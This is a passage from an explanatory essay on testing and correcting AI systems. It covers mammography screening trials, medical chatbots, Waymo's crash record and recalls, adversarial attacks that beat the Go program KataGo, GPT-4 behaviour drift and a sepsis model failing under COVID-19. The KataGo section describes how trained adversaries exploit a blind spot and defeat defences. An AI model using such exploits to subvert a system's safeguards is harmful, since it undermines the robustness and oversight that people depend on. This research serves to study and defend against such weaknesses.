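| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The increase in cancers found is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference of 11 in interval cancers could easily be. The trial was designed only to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on interval cancers, and it did show that.

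The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, but it should have had roughly 76 fewer if the 76 extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms. So most of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly enough to wait for the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer early can still save a life, but the trial hasn't shown that AI support reduces deaths.

The record of earlier software is a reason to insist on trials like this one. American clinics began using computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, in the late 1990s because it had shown promise in tests. Lehman and colleagues (2015) later compared several hundred thousand mammograms read with and without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it.

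The MASAI trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI support can do at least as well as the usual pair of radiologists, with much less reading. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial doesn't show what the software would do alone. Some systems already work alone on narrower tasks. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing the result.

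### Talking to patients

Diagnosis usually starts with a conversation, and automated systems have done less well at this part. Google DeepMind tested an "AI co-clinician" in a randomised simulation of 120 video appointments, with ten doctors playing the patients in 20 invented scenarios. The system could do some things that text-only models can't, such as correcting a patient's inhaler technique. But The Decoder reports that experienced doctors did better overall, especially at spotting warning signs and guiding physical examinations.

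The same system scored 73.3% on the written questions about medicines, well above the doctors with reference books, but it did worse than doctors in a consultation.

Ordinary people may also get much less out of a model than its test scores suggest. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some were given a language model to help, and the rest could use whatever they normally would at home. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the people without them.

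The conversation was a large part of the problem. Users left out important details and didn't always pick the right one of the model's suggestions. The trial used models from 2024, and a newer model's questions may be better. Still, this problem wouldn't have shown up in MAI-DxO's interview format, because the Gatekeeper gives accurate answers in clinical language to every specific question.

Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, has gone further into real care than the other conversational systems discussed here. Between April and November 2025, 98 adults at a Boston primary care practice described their symptoms to it in writing up to five days before an appointment, then saw their clinician as planned. A doctor watched every conversation, ready to stop it, but never had to. Still, if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98.

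The supervising doctors recorded one hallucination (an unsupported claim) and stepped in to clarify something in five conversations, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. One clinician worried that the mention of possible lymphoma had frightened a patient.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the system ranked it first in only 56%. In at least 44 cases, the clinician had read AMIE's report before the appointment, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that the researchers used as ground truth. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each treatment plan rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value, probably partly because AMIE couldn't examine patients or see their full medical records.

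The AMIE study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off. None of these studies shows a machine overtaking doctors at caring for patients from the first complaint to recovery. Most of them didn't test this, and doctors did better than the machine in the simulation that came closest.

### Why correction is slow in medicine

A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, and the software's developers find out no sooner. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, but its count of interval cancers came out in January 2026. A developer who waited for such a count before each correction could make about two a decade.

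Many outcomes are never recorded. Doctors take a biopsy only when something looks suspicious, so researchers can learn much more from the records about false alarms than about missed disease. Researchers had the same problem with jailed defendants in the bail studies. A patient whom an emergency department wrongly sends home may go to a different hospital the next day, and the doctors at the first one may never find out. When researchers use the final diagnosis in the hospital record as ground truth, they also treat any mistaken diagnoses as correct.

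Serious disease is rare among people who attend screening, so measuring a small change takes a lot of them. Suppose a developer wants to measure the share of cancers that a new version catches, to within two percentage points either way. If the share is around 80%, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540 cancers

The AI group in MASAI had 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, including interval cancers. At that rate, the developer needs about 194,000 women, nearly four times as many as were in the AI group.

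Developers can avoid most of this wait by running the new version on stored mammograms whose outcomes they already know. This is a good way to check whether a correction worked and whether it made anything else worse. But stored images come from older scanners and past patients, and developers can't use them to learn how radiologists will react to the new version's output.

Regulation deliberately slows updates to medical AI. Most of it has reached the market as "locked" software, which gives the same output for the same input and doesn't learn from new patients. If the manufacturer wants to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply to the FDA again. These restrictions are useful because retraining can make previously correct answers wrong, and locking the software ensures that hospitals use the version that was tested. But an error the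 manufacturer knows about and could fix stays in every copy while the application is reviewed.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

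For example, suppose a mammography system often fails on images from a new model of scanner. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on such images and release the new version, as long as it catches at least as many cancers as the old one on a separate test set and raises no more false alarms on images from older scanners. Teaching the system to read ultrasound scans would fall outside the plan and normally need a new application. The plan can save months of waiting for permission, but it would still take years to learn patients' outcomes.

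General-purpose language models have the opposite problem, because their developers replace them faster than anyone can test them in patients. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but the study of the 76 emergency patients appeared in *Science* in April 2026, long after better models had replaced it.

The newest model isn't always the best at a given task. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the hard journal cases, compared with 78.9% for the older GPT-5, Inc. Russia reports. With MAI-DxO's panel, GPT-5.5 scored nearly 87%. Nori and colleagues argue that because the panel works with any model, hospitals don't have to keep up with each new release. That may be true of the engineering, but changing the model also changes which patients the system gets wrong, and a hospital would have to test the system again to identify them.

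## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Outcomes are easier to verify in driving than in medicine. People usually know about a crash at once, and companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report their crashes to the government. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, also publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel. The total had reached 271 million miles by June 2026, so researchers can compare the cars with human drivers using real-world driving instead of a test. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even this many miles may not be enough to tell whether the cars kill fewer people.

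### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car crashes λ times a mile on average. The chance that it drives *m* miles without a crash is e^(−λm), the same formula that gives the chance of a software fault causing no failure in *t* hours. If a car has a clean record over *m* miles, we can rule out any crash rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. At the borderline rate,

e^(−λm) = 0.05

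so λm is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The highest rate still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is therefore 3/m. Turned round, a car has to drive 3/λ miles without a crash to show that its rate is below a human rate of λ.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

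| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that would show a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Road death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first three human rates are Waymo's estimates for the streets its cars use, and the last is the national figure from Kalra and Paddock.

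A single death would raise the last requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing a small advantage takes many more miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the human rate would be 25% above theirs. After *N* deaths, the margin of error on the cars' rate is about 1.96/√N of that rate, which falls to 25% when *N* is about 61. The cars would have to drive about 7 billion miles to reach that number, and even then the chance of detecting the difference would be only about even.

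### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) reported that over the 220.6 million driverless miles to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than people would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Waymo's safety website has since added three more months, for a total of 271.3 million miles. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is now 95%, and the other two are still 82%.

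| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages and differences. Three is a small count, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, sorted the crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into eleven types. By the same method, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections by June 2026, where human drivers would have had 404. The advantage was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. A car that constantly monitors the road can avoid hitting the vehicle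 in front, but it can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

To build the human baseline, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people drive 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that also crashed after 100 miles would have the same crash rate as those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

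Waymo then weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because the rates vary by district. For injury crashes, it also assumes that people don't report 32% to the police, an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, so it divides the police count by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, so those two comparisons probably make human drivers look a little safer than they are.

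### An independent estimate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tried another way to make the two sets of crash reports comparable. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

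The researchers started with 1,692 incident records from all companies. After they removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation wasn't driving, 736 crashes remained. They judged that a person would or might have reported 22% of these, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

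The study is still a preprint, and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, though Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars. They had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, so their estimate is independent only in how it treats the crashes.

The estimated safety advantage of Waymo's cars in San Francisco depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo's website reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes and 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS study puts it at 1.27. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area and excludes unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's is weighted toward the streets its cars use and includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

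Underreporting may also explain why the 35% is so low. Waymo (2025) points out that California police records miss many crashes that only damage property. This makes human drivers there look safer than they are in any comparison that includes minor crashes.

In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% *higher* than the human rate, but it came from only two crashes.

### Has the crash rate improved?

If faults caused most of Waymo's crashes and engineers were steadily removing them, its crash rate should be falling. The overall reductions don't show this. The trade site EVMagz reported a 79% reduction in airbag crashes through June 2025. Waymo later reported reductions of 82% through September, 83% through December, and 82% through both March and June 2026. But each figure covers all miles since 2020, so a recent change would hardly affect it.

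Waymo's figures are cumulative, so subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives the crashes in the period between them. The figures to December 2025 show 230 fewer airbag crashes, a reduction of 82.7%, which implies that human drivers would have had 278 and Waymo's cars had 48. The figures to September 2025 imply 39 for Waymo's cars, so they had nine in the last quarter of the year. Waymo added Atlanta in the release to March 2026, but the table leaves it out so that every row covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

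| Period | Miles (millions) | Airbag crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to September 2025 | 127.2 | 39 | 0.31 (0.22–0.42) | 94 | 0.74 (0.60–0.90) |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 9 | 0.21 (0.09–0.39) | 28 | 0.64 (0.43–0.93) |
| January–March 2026 | 44.5 | 17 | 0.38 (0.22–0.61) | 29 | 0.65 (0.44–0.94) |
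| April–June 2026 | 47.5 | 13 | 0.27 (0.15–0.47) | 25 | 0.53 (0.34–0.78) |

The airbag rate nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but the increase could be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur about one time in six.

Adding up the last three rows gives a steadier comparison. Waymo's cars had 39 airbag crashes in the 127 million miles to September 2025 and another 39 in the 136 million miles since. The airbag crash rate fell by 6%, with a margin of error from a 40% fall to a 46% rise. The injury crash rate fell by 18%, with a margin of error from a 39% fall to a 10% rise. A modest improvement is quite possible, but these counts aren't enough to confirm it.

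Older data are also inconclusive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles to October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a lower rate than any in the table. But that rate was based on only three crashes, and Waymo has since widened its definition to include injuries of unknown severity. In the IIHS data, Waymo's police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the drop could also be due to chance.

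The serious crashes are more encouraging. All three happened before October 2025, and Waymo has counted none in roughly 144 million miles since. By the rule above, the recent rate is probably below 3/144, or 0.021 per million miles, which is a tenth of the human rate. That doesn't prove an improvement, because even at a constant rate there would be about a 10% chance of all three falling in the earlier period. The count could also rise, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms the severity, and it marks a case as unknown until it gets the report.

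Waymo's crash rate could stay flat even as its driving improved if its cars had moved to harder streets. Waymo reported that its operations had changed a lot by March 2026, with airport trips and a single service area covering more of the San Francisco Bay Area. But its human baseline suggests that some of the newer streets are easier. By that baseline, human drivers would have had about 1.1 airbag crashes per million miles on the Bay Area miles Waymo added between April and June 2026, compared with 2.1 on its earlier miles there. Waymo may also have revised the baseline between the two releases, which would produce the same pattern.

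Another possibility is that Waymo can do little to prevent most of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Of the 79 airbag crashes that Waymo's website sorts by type, 34 were front-to-rear collisions and 19 were secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. Better software may do little to prevent either type. However, the other 26 crashes show no clear fall either, with 13 before October 2025 and 13 after.

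Waymo seems to have overtaken the average human driver before it had driven most of these miles. Over the first 7.1 million miles, its rate of injury crashes was already 85% below the human rate. In 2017, an earlier IIHS study found that Google's self-driving cars had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers, close to the 68% for Waymo nine years later. Teoh and colleagues conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety while expanding. If a correction loop made Waymo safer than human drivers, much of that improvement therefore happened before the public record was long enough to show it.

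### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and it both supplies the mileage and runs the main comparison. However, the law requires it to report the crashes, and it publishes the files that other researchers need to repeat its calculations. It also discloses mistakes in its release notes, such as a file that wrongly listed eight injury crashes as having no reported injury. Nobody outside the company can check the mileage, but Waymo would have to be overstating it more than fivefold for its true airbag crash rate to be as high as that of human drivers.

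We know much less about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Human drivers in the areas that IIHS studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by June 2026. They had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so at most three of the confirmed cases were fatal. If none were, that would be strong evidence of a lower fatality rate, because the chance of having no fatal crashes at the human rate is only 0.25%. If all three were, the chance of having three or fewer at that rate is 15%. The evidence on serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but it can't replace a direct count.

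The human baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right baseline for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but a sober, attentive driver is harder to beat. Nobody has a good estimate of how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be another useful comparison, but there are no suitable public data on them either.

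Vehicle age explains very little of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven vehicles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones, which have better safety features.

Waymo also chooses where its cars operate. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and the results cover only surface streets, so they don't show how the cars would do on icy roads or freeways. The baseline accounts for location but not time of day, even though late-night driving is more dangerous. This may make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, perhaps because its cars drive more at night.

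Waymo's cars can request more information from a remote worker when the software can't interpret a scene clearly. The crash rates therefore measure the software and its human helpers together, and they don't show how often the cars would crash without that help. An outside audit found that the arrangement meets industry standards for autonomy.

Waymo's cars are often empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Only property was damaged in 81% of the empty cars' crashes, compared with 55% of the occupied cars' crashes. The empty cars probably inflate the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain the airbag results, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

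Andrew J. Hawkins of The Verge reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Crash rates leave out incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance, and they may also miss dangerous faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as the one that led to Waymo's school bus recall. If robotaxis add traffic, some of the safety benefit disappears. At Waymo's current rates, though, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

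### Other companies

Waymo's results can't be extended to its competitors, which use different hardware and software and make their own decisions about when a car is ready. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The crash rate would be about the same as the human average of 4.06 per million miles if those cars had driven 10 million miles, and about twice that if they had driven 5 million.

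The IIHS data end in December 2024, before Tesla began its robotaxi service, and there is no comparable public estimate of that service's crash rate. Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Even accurate crash figures for that system could only show whether the software and driver together were safer than ordinary driving, not whether the software could drive safely alone. The figures would leave out crashes that the software would have caused if an alert driver hadn't stepped in, and they might include some that happened because a driver trusted the software too much.

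A lower crash rate for Waymo therefore shows that a driverless car can beat the average driver under these conditions. Other companies still have to show the same for their own cars.

### The case for early release

A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers still saves some lives, and using it may help engineers improve it. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare releasing cars when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than human drivers. They ran it through 500 scenarios that varied how quickly the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them and how human driving would change.

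In one scenario, driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of American driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators delay the cars until they are nearly perfect in 2040. The cars then reach 80% of driving faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

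The early cars save few lives directly. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of the driving, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would have prevented about 26,600. Early release is valuable in the model mainly because it leads sooner to these safer, more widely used cars.

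The case for releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers depends partly on the assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them. This is plausible because a larger fleet encounters rare situations sooner and a correction can go to every car. But companies can also learn from simulations and from cars with a safety driver on board, so delaying a public release doesn't stop all improvement. Waymo's recent record is weak evidence for the assumption at best, because its cars more than doubled their total mileage in nine months without a clear fall in the crash rate. Waymo's success also doesn't show that releasing cars at the 10% threshold works, because its cars were already far safer than that in their first few million driverless miles.

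The same arithmetic shows how early release could backfire. If a crash caused a backlash that delayed the safer fleet by a single year, the delay would cost about 26,600 lives, as many as the early cars would save in 72 years. Kalra recognised the danger. She thought that the right time for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the research.)

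In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise was accused of withholding video of the dragging from regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide that month. Uber had also halted testing in 2018, after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian.

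Cruise's collapse supports Kalra's warning that one crash can undo a company's progress, but it didn't stop the industry. Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and about 40 million in 2024, judging by the crash counts and rates in the IIHS study. Because Cruise was accused of concealment, its case is also a poor test of how the public would react to an honest company whose car caused a serious injury. Without Cruise's full mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars were safer than human drivers, so it is unclear whether stopping them led to more deaths or fewer.

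## Why do some corrections fail?

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. Waymo found a cause and changed the software in every car within weeks, but the violations continued. The bound on failure rates in ordinary software assumes that a repair works, or allows for an average of *d* failures before it does. In Waymo's case, even the number of faults is unclear.

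### Waymo and the school buses

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, the software sometimes determined that a car that had stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

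On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October based on one media report. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had probably been other such incidents, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

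Waymo's engineers had also noticed that their cars were passing more buses, and they identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November they installed new software that stopped the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus.

Austin's school district has cameras on all its buses. Its lawyers counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road, in a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. But the last of the 19 was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo finished installing the software on 17 November, so the cars in those five cases may still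 have been running the old version.

A violation on 1 December is better evidence that the repair was inadequate. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it. Waymo announced a recall four days later and filed it on 10 December. All 3,067 cars already had the new software, so none had to be brought in.

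Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, and it refused the district's request to stop driving during the school run. Waymo may have been right. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that cameras in Austin record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, compared with 24 by Waymo's cars from August to mid-January. But there are far more human drivers, so a fair comparison requires the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its own count of these encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

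On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the board later added a 25 March violation to its investigation.

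NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the software update was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair. Austin's schools recorded 19 of their first 24 violations before then, so the agency must be counting differently. It may have learned of later incidents or be counting only certain kinds.

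A recall query does not establish that the repair failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, especially in a city with cameras on every bus, but schools were closed for part of that period, and violations can occur without being cited. The first incident that Waymo linked to the August update didn't lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

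### How the repair could have failed

Waymo's diagnosis was probably incomplete. Atlanta's schools had counted six violations since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and a software release in August can't have caused a violation in May. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but by mid-November the two districts had counted 25 violations. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the gap doesn't prove a second cause. However, Austin's head of school transport said that some cars hadn't stopped at all before reaching the bus, whereas the fault Waymo described affects cars that have stopped or are stopping.

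A repair may cover too few situations even when the diagnosis is right. In April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek. The car had detected the water and slowed down but hadn't stopped. As an interim repair, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive if flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A month later, a sudden storm flooded Atlanta before the weather service issued a warning, and a Waymo got stuck before the restrictions took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

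The interim repair relied on predicting floods, so it was of little use when the prediction came too late. Waymo didn't answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). In November, flooded streets in San Francisco stopped several more cars, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

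Waymo has had to correct how its cars handle freeway construction zones more than once. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. In May, seven cars near San Francisco entered construction zones another way, by driving between the cones. Waymo then updated the software to recognise these zones better and slow down when uncertain. Every car had the update by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

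On 5 November, three cars drove into another construction zone. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

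The fault may also be outside the software. In the January bus incident, the car stopped and asked for help, and a human assistant gave the wrong answer. Better software for recognising buses might have made the question unnecessary, but Waymo could also have changed the assistants' training, what they see on screen, or the rule that lets a car pass a bus on the basis of one answer.

Finally, engineers may test a repair too few times, or in conditions too unlike real use, to discover that it has failed. In early December, Austin's schools lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 200. It has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 100 encounters (0.995 to the hundredth power), but a fleet of such cars that meets 1,000 stopped buses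 a week would commit about five violations. By the rule used for crash-free miles, engineers would need about 600 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 200. The encounters would also have to resemble those on real streets, with traffic, glare and children.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Researchers can test repairs much more thoroughly in Go than on public roads. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded for winning. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

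Ordinary amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Its best-known method is to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge number of stones at once. People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

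A program's average strength depends on which positions it meets. Suppose it badly misjudges one in a million of the positions that come up in normal play. With 250 positions in a game, it meets one of these in about one game in 4,000, which hardly affects its results. But an opponent who knows how to create such a position can make the same program fail in nearly every game. Training by self-play probably leaves weaknesses like this in place because both sides misjudge the same positions, so neither has a reason to exploit them.

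In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the weakness, then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that contain the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeatedly training a new adversary and then retraining KataGo against it | 81% |
| Replacing the neural network with a different type | 78% |

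Some of the defences protected the program against known attacks, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the correction worked. Yet most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so retraining had taught the program to handle particular examples without teaching it to judge rings reliably.

This matters less for a program that only plays people who don't know the trick, since it will keep winning. But fraudsters and hackers look for weaknesses on purpose, so a system that screens payments or blocks intruders has to withstand their attacks. A driverless car mostly meets people who aren't trying to make it crash, so average performance is a better measure of its safety, although a large fleet still meets rare situations by chance.

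### Updates that break what worked

Waymo's August release shows another problem. The software already had the rule about getting out of the way, but by Waymo's account, the rule began causing this behaviour only when engineers changed a different part, the predictions. The engineers could have tested the new predictions in isolation, found them more accurate on average and still missed the effect on school buses.

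Users of a language model may not know when it has been updated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version less often followed an instruction to reason step by step. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over the same months.

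The study also asked for short computer programs. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around its code. A person could delete the marks, so the drop isn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar objection to the prime-number result, arguing that the test showed a change in the model's behaviour but not a loss of ability. That objection is fair, but the change would still have broken the product of a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically.

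### When the patients change

A system can also get worse without an update. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and sends an alert if the score is high enough. In spring 2020, hospitals postponed routine treatment and filled with COVID-19 patients, whose fevers and breathing problems can look like sepsis.

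Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

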